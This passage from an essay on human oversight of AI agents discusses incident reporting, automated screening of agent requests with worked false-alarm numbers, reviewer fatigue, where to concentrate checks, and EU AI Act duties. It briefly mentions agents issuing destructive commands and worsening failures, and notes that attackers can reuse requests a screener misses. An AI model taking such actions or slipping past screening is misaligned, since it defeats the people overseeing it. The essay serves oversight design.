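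An AI version of aviation's confidential incident reporting could collect cases such as an engineer approving a destructive command by habit and cancelling it just in time. It might also have given the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May somewhere to report it. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation because only a few people may have worked on a particular model.

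Reporting doesn't guarantee learning, since US airlines did not become safer after near misses in which the danger was not obvious. People also tend to report less when they see no result. A company can slow this decline by telling staff what it changed because of their reports, and by comparing the number of reports with the events in its logs.

### Automated screening

All these measures need human attention, and routine approvals use up a lot of it. Software can free some of that attention by screening an agent's requests and sending only the risky ones to a person. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

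Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. The screener flags nine of the dangerous requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones, 109 in all. A person would need about 14 hours to approve all 10,000 at five seconds each, but about nine hours to study the 109 for five minutes each. About one in 12 of the requests the person sees would be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, so their attention is also less likely to lapse.

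The drawback is that nobody looks at the tenth dangerous request, and an attacker who learns what gets through can use it again. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes software that checks a working agent system every day for known kinds of plausible-looking failure. Such failures had previously gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. When the developers tested the software on four incidents they had held back, it caught none. In an earlier study, people looking at the results as users had caught about 70 percent of 22 incidents. The samples are small, but the results support using software for familiar failures and people for new ones.

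People can also come to trust the screener too much. In the example, 100 of the 109 flags are false alarms, and after a few quiet months the owner may raise the threshold to halve them. If this also lets two more dangerous requests through, nobody may notice. The owner should therefore test the screener with planted dangerous requests, have a person read a random sample of the requests it passes, and repeat the tests whenever the screener or the agent changes.

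The people who remain need to stay fit for the work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular breaks, rotation between tasks and practice doing the underlying job without AI. A study of airport screeners described in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) gives some support for breaks. When the workload was high, the screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that when companies let agents respond first to technical failures, the agents will fix most of them but will one day make a complicated failure worse, and people will join only after several failed repairs. The reasoning is plausible. Limiting how many repairs an agent may attempt before calling a person would reduce the danger.

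### More rules or fewer?

Organizations usually respond to an accident by adding rules, as Amazon did when it required senior approval for some AI-assisted changes. Dekker warns that this can make drift worse. If people skip steps because the procedure doesn't fit the work, a longer procedure will fit even less well, and the gap between rule and practice will widen. Barkett and colleagues also doubt that more rules would be enough. NASA had many layers of panels and reviews before both shuttle accidents, and the *Columbia* board thought these layers had given people false confidence.

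One reply is that people can keep up a few well-chosen checks. The Faros AI figures on code merged without review illustrate how a check that covers everything gets skipped. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that nobody decided to stop reviewing, and thinks reviewers couldn't keep pace with the volume. A company in that position could require human review only for changes to payments, access rights and data deletion. Reviewers would then have time to review those changes properly, and a skipped review would stand out again.

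Concentrating checks on risky work is probably the better approach where overload is the cause, but it depends on knowing which work is risky. NASA also concentrated on the problems it considered serious, and foam was not one of them. An organization that narrows its checks should therefore keep randomly auditing the work it has classed as low risk, even if it drops most other checks there.

### What the EU AI Act requires

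The European Union's AI Act makes some of these measures compulsory for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can notice anomalies, override the output and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, as Mitchell and colleagues note. After release, providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment.

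Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2, 2025, including testing their models and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission has been able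 to fine these developers since August 2, 2026.

These duties would detect some model drift but could easily miss organizational drift. The provider monitors the system's performance, which can hold steady while the deployer's reviewers stop reading. The deployer has to appoint a competent overseer, but the Act sets no minimum rate of review and doesn't require anyone to measure what share of errors the overseer catches. The duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover most near misses.

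Six months of logs may also be too short a record. The hypothetical insurer's checks weakened over two years, so an auditor with only the last six months of logs could not compare them with logs from the launch. The Act's high-risk rules probably would not cover that insurer anyway, because the list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance but not household claims.

The rule on changes of purpose is more promising. A company that changes what a system is for, and so makes it high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to the recruiter who started letting a summarizing tool choose which ten applicants to consider, but only if somebody at the company noticed the change.
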